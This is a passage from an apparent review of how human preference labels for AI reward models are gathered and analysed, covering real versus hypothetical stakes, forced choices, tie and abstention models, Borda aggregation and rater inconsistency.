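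Yang, Toubia and de Jong (2015), in *Attention, Information Processing and Choice in Incentive-Aligned Choice Experiments*, set the chance that a choice would take effect at 0, 1%, 50%, 99% or 100%, and recorded response times and eye movements. As the chance rose, people paid more attention to the options, chose more familiar products and became more sensitive to price, though the effect on price came from people who cared more about the type of product. An earlier analysis by the same researchers had found that attention followed a U-shape, about as high for purely hypothetical choices as for those certain to take effect, and lower in between. Even so, people chose differently when the choice was hypothetical than when it was certain to take effect. The evidence that consequences change what people choose therefore seems stronger than the evidence that they change how closely people look.

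The researchers also got some of the benefit cheaply by starting the questionnaire with a question whose answer had a high chance of being carried out. People then processed information differently throughout the questionnaire, and their estimated preferences changed too. Making every choice real in a labelling session would cost too much, but a developer could start the session with a question like this.

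### An accurate average can hide a wrong attribute effect

Some recent experiments have found no clear difference between average answers with real and with hypothetical stakes, for instance in how patient people are or how many risks they take. Researchers have cited such results as a reason to stop paying for real stakes. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, shows why that doesn't follow if the aim is to measure the effect of something. Consider an invented experiment in which half the participants see a yogurt with an organic label and half see it without:

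| | Real money | Hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| Buys without the label | 40% | 45% |
| Buys with the label | 60% | 55% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |
| Effect of the label | 20 points | 10 points |

The averages match perfectly, but the hypothetical version gets only half the effect of the label. In general, the bias in the average is

b + (share who see the label) × c

where b is the bias among people who don't see the label and c is the bias in the label's effect. Here b is +5 and c is −10, and with half the participants seeing the label they cancel out. Knowing the average alone, a researcher cannot recover c. That takes an experiment that randomly varies both the label and the stakes.

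Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that had done this. In one, by Ceccato and colleagues, participants divided five euros between themselves and a stranger, and the money started in either their own envelope or the stranger's. With hypothetical money, people gave away 9.3 percentage points more on average, while the effect of starting with the money in their own envelope shifted by 9.5 points in the opposite direction. The estimate of that shift is imprecise and could just about be due to chance. In a yogurt experiment by Fang and colleagues, hypothetical stakes raised purchases by 18 points but changed the effect of shopping in virtual reality by only about 5, which was not distinguishable from zero. Hypothetical stakes can therefore bias the average a lot and a treatment's effect only a little, or the reverse.

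The most worrying example is a vaccination study by Campos-Mercade and colleagues. People who said they would get vaccinated were much more likely to do so, which would normally count as good evidence that the survey question was valid. But when the researchers offered donations as an incentive, stated willingness fell while actual vaccinations rose.

In forced pairwise choices, the average selection rate is always 50%, so comparing averages would find no bias even if every attribute effect were wrong.

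### What a rater is missing

A rater usually didn't ask the question, doesn't need the answer, won't act on it and won't suffer if it is wrong. A tenant who asks how to get a deposit back may know that the landlord has already ignored two emails, so advice to send a friendly email is useless, though a rater may find it sensible. The tenant needs the money, so leaving out a deadline matters more than a pleasant tone. A plan with twelve steps looks more thorough to a rater than to the tenant, who has to find the contract, fill in a form and perhaps go to court. If the form is the wrong one, the tenant loses the deposit and the rater never hears about it.

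The shopping experiments suggest a direction that some of these gaps might take. People who don't have to pay give too little weight to price. Similarly, raters who don't have to use a response may give too little weight to the time and effort of using it, and too much to features that look good on the page. Nobody has shown this for responses, and raters may also dislike long responses because they are bored.

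Some developers and researchers ask raters to imagine being the user. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), outside raters judged conversations between a person and a chatbot "as if they were the users", and the people who had taken part also gave ratings. Such instructions can change what a rater looks for, but the rater still lacks information that only the user has. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), two in-house raters, one of them a specialist in code and mathematics, checked responses that a model had revised after feedback from real users. The raters marked some examples as "unfamiliar" and said they could not be sure that the revisions had introduced no new faults.

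### Pay for agreement is a different stake

Raters often have money at stake, but they are usually paid for agreement. Developers mix in questions they already have answers to, or compare raters with one another, and use the results to decide on bonuses or further work. A rater who wants the bonus should then pick the response the checker will expect, whatever the rater or the user would prefer. Suppose a rater thinks a blunt response is better but expects seven in ten others to pick the polite one. The rater does best to pick the polite one when paid for agreement, but would do best to pick the blunt one under incentive alignment.

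*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) tested known-answer questions on 90 raters. In one version, the researchers took the questions from an existing dataset, choosing those where a reward model's predictions were most certain, with a predicted preference above 99.99%. Raters who got all of these right were also more accurate on the other questions. This is a reasonable way to catch people who aren't reading. But accuracy here meant matching labels someone else had recorded, and the known-answer questions were easy for an existing reward model, so a rater could do well on them and have little idea what a user needs.

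*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that whether a developer should pay for agreement depends on what it wants from raters. If raters are there to apply the developer's standards to more cases than its staff could judge, it makes sense to test them against the developer's answers. Agreement is also informative if they are reporting facts. But if they are supposed to represent a population's preferences, disagreement is part of what the developer wants to learn, and penalising it destroys information. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) similarly argues that preference labelling typically has no true label because people can legitimately want different things. The contracts it proposes still pay raters according to a signal of their work's quality, so raters have a stake in the labelling but not in the response.

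Bonuses don't reliably make workers attentive either. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), researchers spent almost £800 on crowdworkers, screened them beforehand and offered a bonus for passing an attention check designed to be easy to spot. Only 24% passed. The texts were long, and the workers may have decided that the bonus wasn't worth the effort of reading them carefully.

### Do people with a stake choose differently between responses?

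Direct evidence is scarce. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have shown people the same pairs of responses, randomly assigned whether their choices had consequences, and compared what they picked. Several studies have similar enough designs to be useful.

*Copilot Arena* (2025) describes a tool that shows programmers two suggestions from different models for the next piece of their code. The programmer accepts one with a keyboard shortcut, and the researchers count this as a vote for the model that wrote it. Unlike the usual rater, these programmers are working on their own problem and need the code. The suggestion they accept goes straight into their program, and they have to fix it if it breaks. But they choose quickly in the middle of other work, a bad suggestion is easy to delete, and a fault that appears a month later won't change the vote.

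In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 participants from 52 countries to talk to four models at once about topics they chose, then rate the models and say how much they would pay for a weekly subscription. The researchers used the lottery with a random price, but nobody actually paid. The highest-rated model also received the highest bid 72% of the time. Ratings and other explicit judgements agreed much less often with behaviour, such as which model participants wrote to first and how much they wrote. That agreement was roughly 30% to 39%, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random among four models.

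If people say they prefer one model but write more to another, they may be acting against their stated preference, or how much they write may be a poor measure of preference. Someone may write more to a model because the conversation is interesting, or because it still hasn't answered the question. The close match between ratings and bids is only weak evidence that the ratings reflect real preferences, since both were hypothetical and each person gave them within minutes of each other.

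*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) also asked raters how much they would pay to get the better of two responses. The researchers considered real payment too difficult to arrange for language models and argued that it rarely makes a major difference, citing a 2005 meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues. Fitzgerald cites the same meta-analysis for an average bias of 35% in hypothetical answers. Even if the average bias were zero, raters could still overvalue some qualities of a response and undervalue others.

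Experiments can have people pay real money for their choices, at least when the choice is whether to use a tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants received a fixed sum and could bid from it for the chance to use an AI tool on a task that paid $0.50 if they succeeded. Such a bid mostly measures whether people expect the tool to work. Other experiments suggest that stakes change how people treat what a model tells them. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants who could earn or lose money asked for AI advice less often and gave more correct answers when advice was available. But they were answering factual questions, and stakes may not make people more careful when they choose between two poems.

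*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) offers the best model for a labelling task. In its experiment, 267 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and wrote instructions describing their preferences. One AI agent received the choices and another received the instructions, and each then chose between new lotteries on the person's behalf. Participants knew that one of the agents' decisions could determine their bonus, so they had reason to teach the agents well. The agent given the choices matched what people later chose for themselves 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the agent given the instructions. An agent given only two choices did as well as one given the instructions.

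Paired choices can have real consequences for the person choosing, and a model can learn things from them that people struggle to put into words. But the experiment used lotteries, which are much simpler than written responses. Everyone in it also faced real consequences, so it can't show whether hypothetical choices would have worked less well.

### A labelling task with a stake

Copying this design for written responses runs into a problem that dinner specials don't have. A diner who picks the duck doesn't get the noodles, but a person who has read two responses has both, whichever one they pick. For the choice to matter, it has to decide something they haven't received yet. One possible version would go like this:

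1. Participants bring five jobs that they have to do in the coming week anyway, such as a complaint to a landlord or a spreadsheet that needs fixing.
2. For each job, two models read the participant's description and write a short plan or a sample of the work. The participant picks one, with no ties.
3. The researchers draw one of the five jobs at random. The model that won on that job completes it, and the participant receives only that version to use.
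4. A second group, assigned at random, makes the same kind of choices but knows that they will have no effect. Its members also get one job done, by a model that the researchers pick by lot, so that both groups have the same reason to take part.
5. Paid raters who have no connection to the jobs choose between the same pairs.

Both groups of participants brought their own jobs, so comparing them would show the effect of the stake. Comparing the hypothetical group with the paid raters would show the effect of judging someone else's request. If the researchers also varied one feature at random, such as how much work a plan leaves to the participant, they could see whether that feature's effect changes with the stakes.

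Measuring how a stake changes people's choices would take a lot of data. Suppose people with a stake choose the less demanding plan 70% of the time and people without one choose it 60% of the time. Researchers would need about 350 comparisons in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and about 1,400 if the rates were 70% and 65%. They would need more if each person made several comparisons, because choices by the same person tend to be similar. But a developer would only need to run the experiment on a sample of its data to learn whether its ordinary labels overvalue demanding plans.

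The task would work for letters and spreadsheets. It would be hard to justify for a question such as whether to stop taking a medicine, because a lottery would then decide whose medical advice a person received. For those questions, developers would need another way to check how well raters' choices reflect their real preferences.

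## What does forcing a choice hide?

Giving raters a stake in the outcome may change which response they pick, but they have the same two options. Raters who find both responses equally good, or who would reject both, still have to pick one. A rater who slightly prefers A gives the same answer as one who thinks B is dangerous. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the number of raters who picked each response, so it can't distinguish these cases.

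### When most raters don't mind

Suppose 100 raters compare two responses. Eighty are indifferent, 15 prefer A and 5 prefer B. If the 80 each toss a coin, A wins 55% of the votes and scores 0.20 higher than B. If the developer lets raters declare a tie and then drops the ties, A wins 75% of the remaining votes and scores 1.10 higher. But if all 80 pick the longer response, B, then B wins 85% and scores 1.73 higher than A.

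Suppose 20 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, and the other 80 have no preference but must choose. If the 80 choose at random, A still leads, but by only about 60 to 40. If they all choose B because it is longer, B wins 80 to 20. A reward model trained on such choices would learn to favor length over whatever the 20 had noticed, and it might do so even on prompts where people want a short answer.

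Statisticians have extended the Bradley–Terry model to include ties. In a version that P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published in 1967, each rater perceives the difference between two responses with some random error, and declares a tie if the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold t:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B) − t)))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(B) − s(A) − t)))

All other judgements are ties. When t is zero, there are no ties, and the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. For the 100 raters, t is 2.34 and the score gap is 0.60.

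Roger Davidson's version, from 1970, has no threshold. It treats a tie as a third answer with a weight of its own:

weight of A = exp(s(A))

weight of B = exp(s(B))

weight of a tie = ν × exp((s(A) + s(B)) / 2)

The chance of each answer is its weight divided by the sum of all three weights, and ν sets how common ties are. A tie is most likely when the scores are equal. The odds of A against B don't depend on ν, so the 15 raters for A and 5 for B give a score gap of ln 3, or 1.10, the same as if the developer had dropped the ties.

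These methods disagree because each makes a different assumption about what the 80 would do if they had to choose:

| Assumption | How many of the 80 pick A | A's share of all 100 | Score gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| They pick the longer response | 0 | 15% | −1.73 |
| They toss a coin | 40 | 55% | 0.20 |
| They lean slightly towards A (Rao–Kupper) | 50 | 65% | 0.60 |
| They split like the raters who decided (Davidson, or dropping ties) | 60 | 75% | 1.10 |

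Neither tie model accounts for raters picking the longer response by default when they have no preference. A developer could check for this by randomly giving half the raters a tie button and forcing the other half to choose. If A leads among raters with the button and B leads among those without it, the raters forced to choose are breaking ties for reasons that have little to do with preference.

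Tie models have an advantage over dropping ties when one value of t or ν has to fit a whole dataset. Suppose ν is 1, so that raters call a tie a third of the time when two responses are equally good. A pair with 80% ties is then unusually close, and Davidson's formula gives it a gap of about 0.30. Dropping the ties would give 1.10, because it discards the evidence that most raters saw little difference.

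The dataset of Wang and colleagues contains ties even though its raters couldn't declare one. Raters compared each pair of responses on a six-step scale that runs from −3 to 3 without a zero. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements that agreed most and removed the pair if those differed by more than two points. Otherwise, they averaged the three and rounded to the nearest whole number. If the difference is measured between the highest and lowest judgements, a pair on which the three raters favored different responses can pass this filter only if all three said "slightly better" (−1 or 1). Their average is then a third of a point either way, which rounds to zero, a tie.

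Wang and colleagues released these pairs but didn't use them to train their reward models, so every training pair had three raters who preferred the same response. Leaving these pairs out probably removes many careless judgements, but it also removes most of the pairs that could have taught a reward model which differences people don't care about.

### When neither response is any good

Suppose 100 people ask for a poem and see two drafts. Seventy-two would use A, 24 would use B and 4 would use neither. Another 100 people ask a legal question and see two answers. Thirty would use A, 10 would use B and 60 would use neither. If the people who would use neither split three to one in favor of A when forced to choose, A wins 75% of the time on both prompts. The forced choices are identical even though the legal answers are much worse than the poems.

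A "neither" button could solve this problem. Health researchers who let people decline every treatment can set the score for declining at zero. A response's score is then the logarithm of a ratio, the number of people who chose it divided by the number who chose neither. The two poems score 2.89 and 1.79, while the legal answers score −0.69 and −1.79. The gap between the two responses is 1.10 on both prompts, but the scores now have a zero point, so they can be compared across prompts if people are equally strict about what they would accept.

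This calculation assumes that the people who reject both options would have split like everyone else. If they wouldn't have, letting people abstain can change the size of an attribute effect and even reverse its direction, as Miller and Ziegler (2024) show in *Preferential abstention in conjoint experiments*. The change depends on how many respondents would rather abstain than choose a profile without the features they want, and on how those respondents rank the options they dislike.

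Forcing a choice can reverse which option wins, as an invented example shows. One hundred people see a long and a short version of a news story about a budget. Forty of them would read the story, and 30 of those prefer the long version. The other 60 have no interest in the budget. When forced to choose, 50 of them pick the short version because it would be over sooner, and 10 pick the long one. The short version then wins by 60 to 40. If the 60 uninterested people can abstain and do so, the long version wins by 30 to 10. An editor who relied on the forced choices would shorten the story to suit people who would not read either version.

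Miller and Ziegler (2022) replicated two conjoint experiments and found that leaving out a realistic option to abstain could change the estimates. In their replication of Mummolo's study of news stories, they randomly assigned some respondents to choose one story from each pair and others to choose one or abstain.

Forcing a choice doesn't always distort results this much. Smith and Kolcava (2024), in *Measuring Absolute and Relative Levels of Policy Support using Conjoint Choice Experiments*, asked Americans about carbon taxes using several response methods. Relative support for different policies was similar across methods, but overall support varied substantially with the method and with whether people could abstain. A forced choice may therefore be enough to learn which of two carbon taxes people prefer, but not whether they want one at all.

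Wang and colleagues removed every pair that any rater had marked "Neither response is valid", so their reward model learned nothing from those votes about what makes a response unacceptable. The rule also removes more pairs when more raters judge each pair. If each rater has a 5% chance of giving this answer to any pair, the rule removes 14% of pairs with three raters and 23% with five. A developer could instead keep these votes and use them to train a separate model that predicts whether people would accept a response.

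### The Moral Machine dispute

People sometimes object to the question itself. The Moral Machine website asked visitors which of two accidents a self-driving car should cause. The scenarios varied in nine respects, including how many people would die and their age, sex and social status. The researchers used conjoint analysis on answers from millions of people and reported preferences for saving the young over the old and women over men.

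Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that many people didn't want cars to consider traits such as gender at all. They recruited roughly representative samples of about 1,200 people each in the United States and Britain. Some participants had to say whether a car should save men or women, for example, while others could also say that it should treat both equally. Of those forced to choose, 87.7% chose to save women. Of those given the third option, 97.9% chose equal treatment.

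In the Moral Machine itself, the preference for saving women was weak, probably because a visitor might have to weigh a person's sex against the number of deaths, and the number usually mattered more. Bigman and Gray's forced question was about sex alone, so even a faint lean could decide the answer. An 88% majority for saving women is therefore weak evidence of how much people care about it. Similarly, if two responses differ only in their use of bullet points, raters who don't care about bullet points could still produce a large majority for them.

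In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues defended the Moral Machine, which they had created. They pointed out that the first two options in Bigman and Gray's question mentioned killing, while the third referred only to treating lives equally. People might have found the third option less attractive if it had said that the car should kill children and elderly people indiscriminately.

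Bigman and Gray had run a second study with 843 people to check for this. The third option now said that the car should decide whom to save and kill without considering personal features. Awad and colleagues note that support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. But 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore sex, 88.8% fitness and 84.7% status. The only clear exception was obeying the law, where 53.1% wanted cars to spare law-abiding people over lawbreakers. The wording changed the size of the majorities for equal treatment but can't explain most of them.

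Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After judging 13 scenarios, visitors could set a slider for each attribute, with equal treatment in the middle. Among 585,531 people who did so, the most common position was the middle for sex and fitness, but for age people clearly favoured the young. The two methods clearly disagreed only on social status. People had favoured high-status characters when choosing between accidents, but wanted equal treatment on the sliders.

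However, each slider started at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, based on their earlier choices, rather than in the middle. People who left a slider alone or moved it only a little would therefore seem to confirm those choices. Awad and colleagues got similar results when they counted only the sliders that people had moved, but the starting point can also influence where people move a slider. The visitors had also chosen to take part and weren't selected to represent the population.

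In both teams' data, therefore, most people don't want cars to consider sex, fitness or status. The results still differ on age, since about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment of children and elderly people.

### A majority that barely cares

A forced choice also hides how much the answer matters to each person. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. It could tell them about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. Most of the company's customers have high incomes and would rather read about something else, so they choose responses that leave the grant out. Training then makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, and the students who need it may never hear about it.

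Say that 80% of students have high incomes and each lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% each gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant adds 3.2 points of benefit per student on average, but it loses the comparison by 80 to 20. It would lose by the same margin if the poorer students gained only 1 point each, and then leaving the grant out would be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

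The student's income is an example of what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the reward model's input. If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each response independently, the Bradley–Terry ranking usually matches the ranking by average benefit. The two rankings can differ when some responses divide people more than others do.

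They also show how the Bradley–Terry model combines conflicting preferences. If every pair of responses is equally likely to come up for comparison, the model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. A response's Borda count depends on how often it wins on average against the others. Suppose 51% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 49% rank them B, C, A:

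| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 51% | 0 |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% | 0.71 |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% | −0.80 |

A beats each rival 51 to 49, but B gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to C. From these scores, the model predicts that B will beat A 67% of the time, when B actually wins 49%. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, training would multiply the odds of B against A by about 1,200.

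Many people would still choose B for the group, since nobody ranks it last and 49% rank A last. But B leads only because the developer included C. Without C, A would have come out slightly ahead. Developers choose which models write the candidate responses, so adding one that writes a worse version of B can make B look better than A.

People can also exploit this rule by misreporting their preferences. If the 51% who like A best pretend to prefer C to B, the average win rates become 51% for A, 50% for C and 49% for B, and A wins. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but users who want a chatbot to take their side on a political question might do it.

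### What the scores recover

The ranking by Borda count assumes that every pair is equally likely to be compared, which is rarely true of a real dataset. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a more general account that starts from the actual share of people who choose each response in each pair, without assuming that those shares come from underlying scores. If a set of scores can reproduce all the shares, training with enough data finds it. Otherwise, training finds the scores whose predictions come closest overall, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data.

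In the example with A, B and C, the winner therefore depends on which pairs the developer collects, even when the responses and the raters' preferences stay the same. If raters never compare B with C, a set of scores can fit the data perfectly, with A first by 0.04 and B and C tied, although every rater prefers B to C.

More data doesn't fix this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues created one artificial dataset that the Bradley–Terry model could fit and one that it couldn't. After 131,072 comparisons, the predicted choice shares were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points on the first dataset and 6.6 points on the second.

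They also prove that the Bradley–Terry model can fit the data whenever the winning and losing responses to each prompt are statistically independent. Developers therefore have reason to be suspicious of data in which someone made each winning response by editing the losing one.

The missing comparisons also matter in practice. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on four public datasets and tested them all on comparisons from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset. A model trained on UltraFeedback was right 82% of the time. Models trained on two datasets that emphasise safety were right only 74% and 75% of the time, even though they had learned fairly large score gaps. Their training data contained less information about the differences that mattered in the test. Another reward model supplied the correct answers, so these figures measure agreement with that model rather than with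 people.

### Asking how strongly people feel

Developers can ask raters how much better one response is, as Wang and colleagues did, but raters don't all use such a scale in the same way. In their dataset, most judgements clustered near "better" for general, scientific and programming prompts, and around "slightly better" or a tie for prompts in other languages. Different companies supplied the raters for the two groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that one company may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements, though the prompts in other languages may also have been easier, so the responses differed less. If training can change a rating from "slightly better" to "better", the scale is a poor way to compare the strength of different raters' preferences.

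Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that needs no extra questions. Their reward model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single number, and the range widens when people's choices conflict. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The model had no data on which criterion each rater had used. A standard reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. When they used the low end of each range as the score, one version of their model made this error on 13% of the prompts, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

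This works well when a response that divides raters is likely to be dangerous. It would work badly for the Pell Grant, which also divides people, because a cautious developer would then avoid mentioning it. Detecting disagreement doesn't show whether the minority is right to care.

### Do attribute effects show what the majority wants?

Political scientists have had a similar argument about conjoint experiments. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) show in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that an attribute can have a positive effect when most people prefer the opposite, even if every respondent is perfectly rational. They point out that researchers often read such an effect as a sign that most people like the attribute.

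The mayoral candidates can illustrate this if we change the voters. Suppose 60% of voters care most about electing a candidate who supports the tram. Between candidates who agree about the tram, they prefer the experienced one. The other 40% care most about electing a newcomer and use the tram as their tie-breaker. All four kinds of candidate are equally common, and voters choose at random between identical ones.

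Experience raises a candidate's chance of being chosen by 25 percentage points among the tram voters and lowers it by 50 points among the others. The attribute effect is therefore 0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 50, or −5 points, although 60% of voters prefer experience when everything else is equal.

Defenders of the attribute effect reply that −5 correctly measures the effect on vote share, not how many people prefer experience. If candidates like these ran against each other, having experience would lower a candidate's share of the vote by 5 points on average. Most people might also prefer a right-handed mayor to a left-handed one, all else equal, but this hardly affects an election because almost everyone cares more about something else. The defenders add that a typical conjoint experiment collects too few choices from each person to estimate reliably what share of people prefer an attribute. Abramson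 and colleagues show how to calculate upper and lower limits for that share.

Both sides have the arithmetic right, and the attribute effect helps researchers predict vote shares. It combines people's preferences much as a Borda count does, so a strong preference counts for more than a weak one. But strength here means how often an attribute decides a choice, not how much someone gains from it. The students who need the Pell Grant may always choose responses that mention it, but they still get only one vote per comparison. A developer who trains one chatbot for everyone therefore can't take a high reward score as evidence that most people want a response, or that it would do the most good.

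### Why force a choice at all?

Letting people avoid a choice can be as misleading as forcing one. A tired rater who can press "tie" may press it every time, much as many Swiss respondents accepted every applicant. Forcing a choice at least makes people look for a difference. The trade-offs that Clayton and colleagues see in real decisions also apply to language models, because a model has to produce one response even if people would be happy with several.

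In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied what can happen when respondents don't have to choose, using 24 language models instead of people. They asked the models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, mattered more, and then gave them dilemmas in which such values conflicted. They ranked the values by each method and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

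Letting the models answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions improved the agreement. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7, apparently because its remaining answers reflected firmer preferences. But when the researchers allowed the same answers in the dilemmas, many models used them so often that too few choices were left for a reliable ranking, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. People may choose these answers less often than the models did, but a developer who adds a tie button will probably need more judgements.

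A forced choice can also capture weak preferences that a tie would hide, but whether this helps depends on how weak they are. Suppose 1,000 raters judge a pair, and 200 of them have a clear preference, with 150 for A and 50 for B. If we count only these 200, A's lead over an even split is 7.1 times the standard error, which measures how much the count would vary by chance. If the other 800 must choose and 60% of them pick A, the figure rises to 8.2. If only 55% pick A, it falls to 5.7, because their near-random choices add more noise than information. Forcing a choice helps here only if at least 58% of the undecided raters lean towards A, and it can do harm if they use length as a tie-breaker.

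Ranking several options is another way to get more information from each rater. Ahrenshop and Kosmidis (2026) criticise forced choices as statistically inefficient and sometimes unrealistic, and they prove that rankings can estimate the same attribute effects. A rater who ranks three responses provides three comparisons after reading three texts, while three separate pairs could require reading six. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because a rater who misreads one response can get two of them wrong. The method also assumes that adding a third option doesn't change how people compare the first two. Ahrenshop and Kosmidis provide a way to test this assumption.

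A developer can keep most of the benefits of forcing by having raters pick A or B, then say whether they had a real preference and whether they would use the response they picked. The 80 indifferent raters would still have to look for a difference, but the developer could give their picks less weight and check whether they had simply chosen the longer response. The 60 people who disliked both legal answers could say so, and the developer would still have their comparison. The extra questions take a few seconds, much less time than reading two long responses.

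## How much of a recorded choice is noise or made up on the spot?

Raters who have no real preference may choose differently if they see the same pair again. Researchers can check for this by showing raters the same pair twice and measuring repeat agreement, the share of cases in which the two answers match. A rater who tosses a coin each time will agree with themselves about half the time.

### Asking the same person twice

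Clayton and colleagues reran eight published conjoint experiments with new American respondents, on subjects such as housing developments, climate agreements and immigration. Each respondent made five choices, then repeated the first with the left and right profiles swapped, so anyone who always clicked on the left would contradict themselves. On average, 77% of respondents chose the same profile both times, with a range of 73.0% to 80.7% across the eight experiments.

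These figures come from 3,289 respondents and exclude those who failed an attention check. Across all 13 surveys in the project, none of the 9,472 respondents reported noticing that a question was repeated.

Only a few minutes passed between the two answers, so few people can have changed their minds. In another survey, Clayton and colleagues waited about a week and found that people made the same conjoint choice 79.5% of the time. The same people repeated their answers to ordinary questions about their party and policy preferences 86.7% to 97.4% of the time. The difficulty of comparing whole profiles therefore seems to explain more of the inconsistency than the delay does.

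Averages can be stable even when individuals choose inconsistently. New data yielded estimates of 170 attribute effects, and the median within-study correlation between these and the original estimates was 0.9. Thousands of choices can show fairly reliably which attributes people tend to choose, even though a single choice is weak evidence of what one person wants.

### From repeat agreement to swapping error

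The swapping error, τ, is the probability that a recorded choice is the opposite of the respondent's preference, which Clayton and colleagues treat as fixed. Two answers match if both are right or both are wrong, so:

repeat agreement = (1 − τ)² + τ²

Solved for τ, this gives:

τ = (1 − √(2 × repeat agreement − 1)) / 2

At 75% agreement, the error rate τ is 0.146, so about 15% of recorded choices are the wrong way round. This is lower than the 25% disagreement rate because a mistake in just one of the two answers makes them differ.

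Swapping error makes attribute effects look smaller. Suppose people prefer a candidate with experience 57% of the time and one without it 43% of the time, a true effect of 14 points. If 15% of choices are swapped, the recorded figures are 55% and 45%, and the effect appears to be only 10 points. Collecting more choices doesn't help, because swapping always pulls the recorded share towards 50%. But a researcher who knows τ can undo the damage:

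true effect = recorded effect / (1 − 2τ)

true share = (recorded share − τ) / (1 − 2τ)

The correction assumes that a respondent's errors in the two answers are independent. If a respondent misreads the same word the same way both times, the answers match and the formula counts them as reliable. The correction also assumes that errors are unrelated to which option people prefer, and that τ is below one half.

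Using one value of τ for a whole survey is simplest if all pairs are equally error-prone. Clayton and colleagues tested this with 48 pairs of news articles, each shown to two separate samples. Pairs with low repeat agreement in one sample mostly didn't have low agreement in the other. The correlation was weak (0.23) and could be due to chance.

Repeat agreement did differ between groups, however, and the pattern was similar in both samples, with a correlation of 0.85. Younger, male and non-white respondents were often less consistent. People in a less consistent group will seem to have weaker preferences even if they care just as much, so researchers need to correct each group separately. When Clayton and colleagues did this, about 5% of the differences between groups changed sign. In one published study, men and women had differed by 4 points in how they judged immigrants who had previously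 entered the country without authorisation. After correction, the gap was half a point and no longer distinguishable from zero. A developer who compares raters from two countries or two labelling companies could likewise mistake a difference in consistency for a difference in preferences.

### Raters who came back after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of people judging AI responses. Participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT histories. For each question, they compared two responses from the same model, one generated with personal information about them and one without. They answered on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

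Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response as before in 51 pairs (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". They were judging responses to their own questions, so guessing what a stranger wanted can't explain the inconsistency.

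Clayton and colleagues' formula converts 68% agreement to a swapping error of 20%. But with 75 comparisons, the margin of error on the 68% is about 11 points either way, so the swapping error could be anywhere between 12% and 31%. The true uncertainty is larger because the comparisons came from only ten people. Participants could also change their answer to "about the same", which counted as disagreement, so some of the 24 mismatches may not have been reversals.

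### Two readings of the same 68%

Someone who chooses A four times out of five may always prefer A but record the wrong answer 20% of the time. Or they may record every answer correctly but have a preference that varies, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, so that they prefer A with probability 0.8. The score gap is then ln 4, or 1.39. In both cases, their answers to the same question asked twice would match 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the time.

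The two can also be combined. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses a general formula in which errors in the two directions can have different rates. If the rates are the same, and P is the chance that the person really prefers A at that moment, it becomes:

recorded share for A = (1 − τ) × P + τ × (1 − P)

| Explanation | Swapping error τ | Real preference for A (P) | Recorded choices of A | Repeat agreement | True score gap |
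|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference, recorded with errors | 20% | 100% | 80% | 68% | Unlimited |
| Some of each | 10% | 87.5% | 80% | 68% | 1.95 |
| Varying preference, recorded correctly | 0% | 80% | 80% | 68% | 1.39 |

Asking about the same pair more times wouldn't distinguish between these explanations, because they all predict independent answers, each with an 80% chance of being A.

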